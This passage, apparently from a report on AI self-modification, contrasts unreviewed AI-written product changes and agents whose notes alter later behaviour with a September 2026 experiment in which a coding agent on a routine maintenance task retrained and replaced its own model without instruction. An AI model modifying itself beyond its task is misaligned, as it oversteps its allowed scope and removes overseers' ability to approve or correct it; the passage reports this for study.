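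Some existing practices come close. The software company that He and colleagues studied let many AI-written changes through without human review, but these were changes to its products, not to the AI system. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can also alter its later behaviour without anyone approving each note, even though its code stays the same. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a controlled experiment from September 2026 in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model behind both an application and the agent itself, without being told to.
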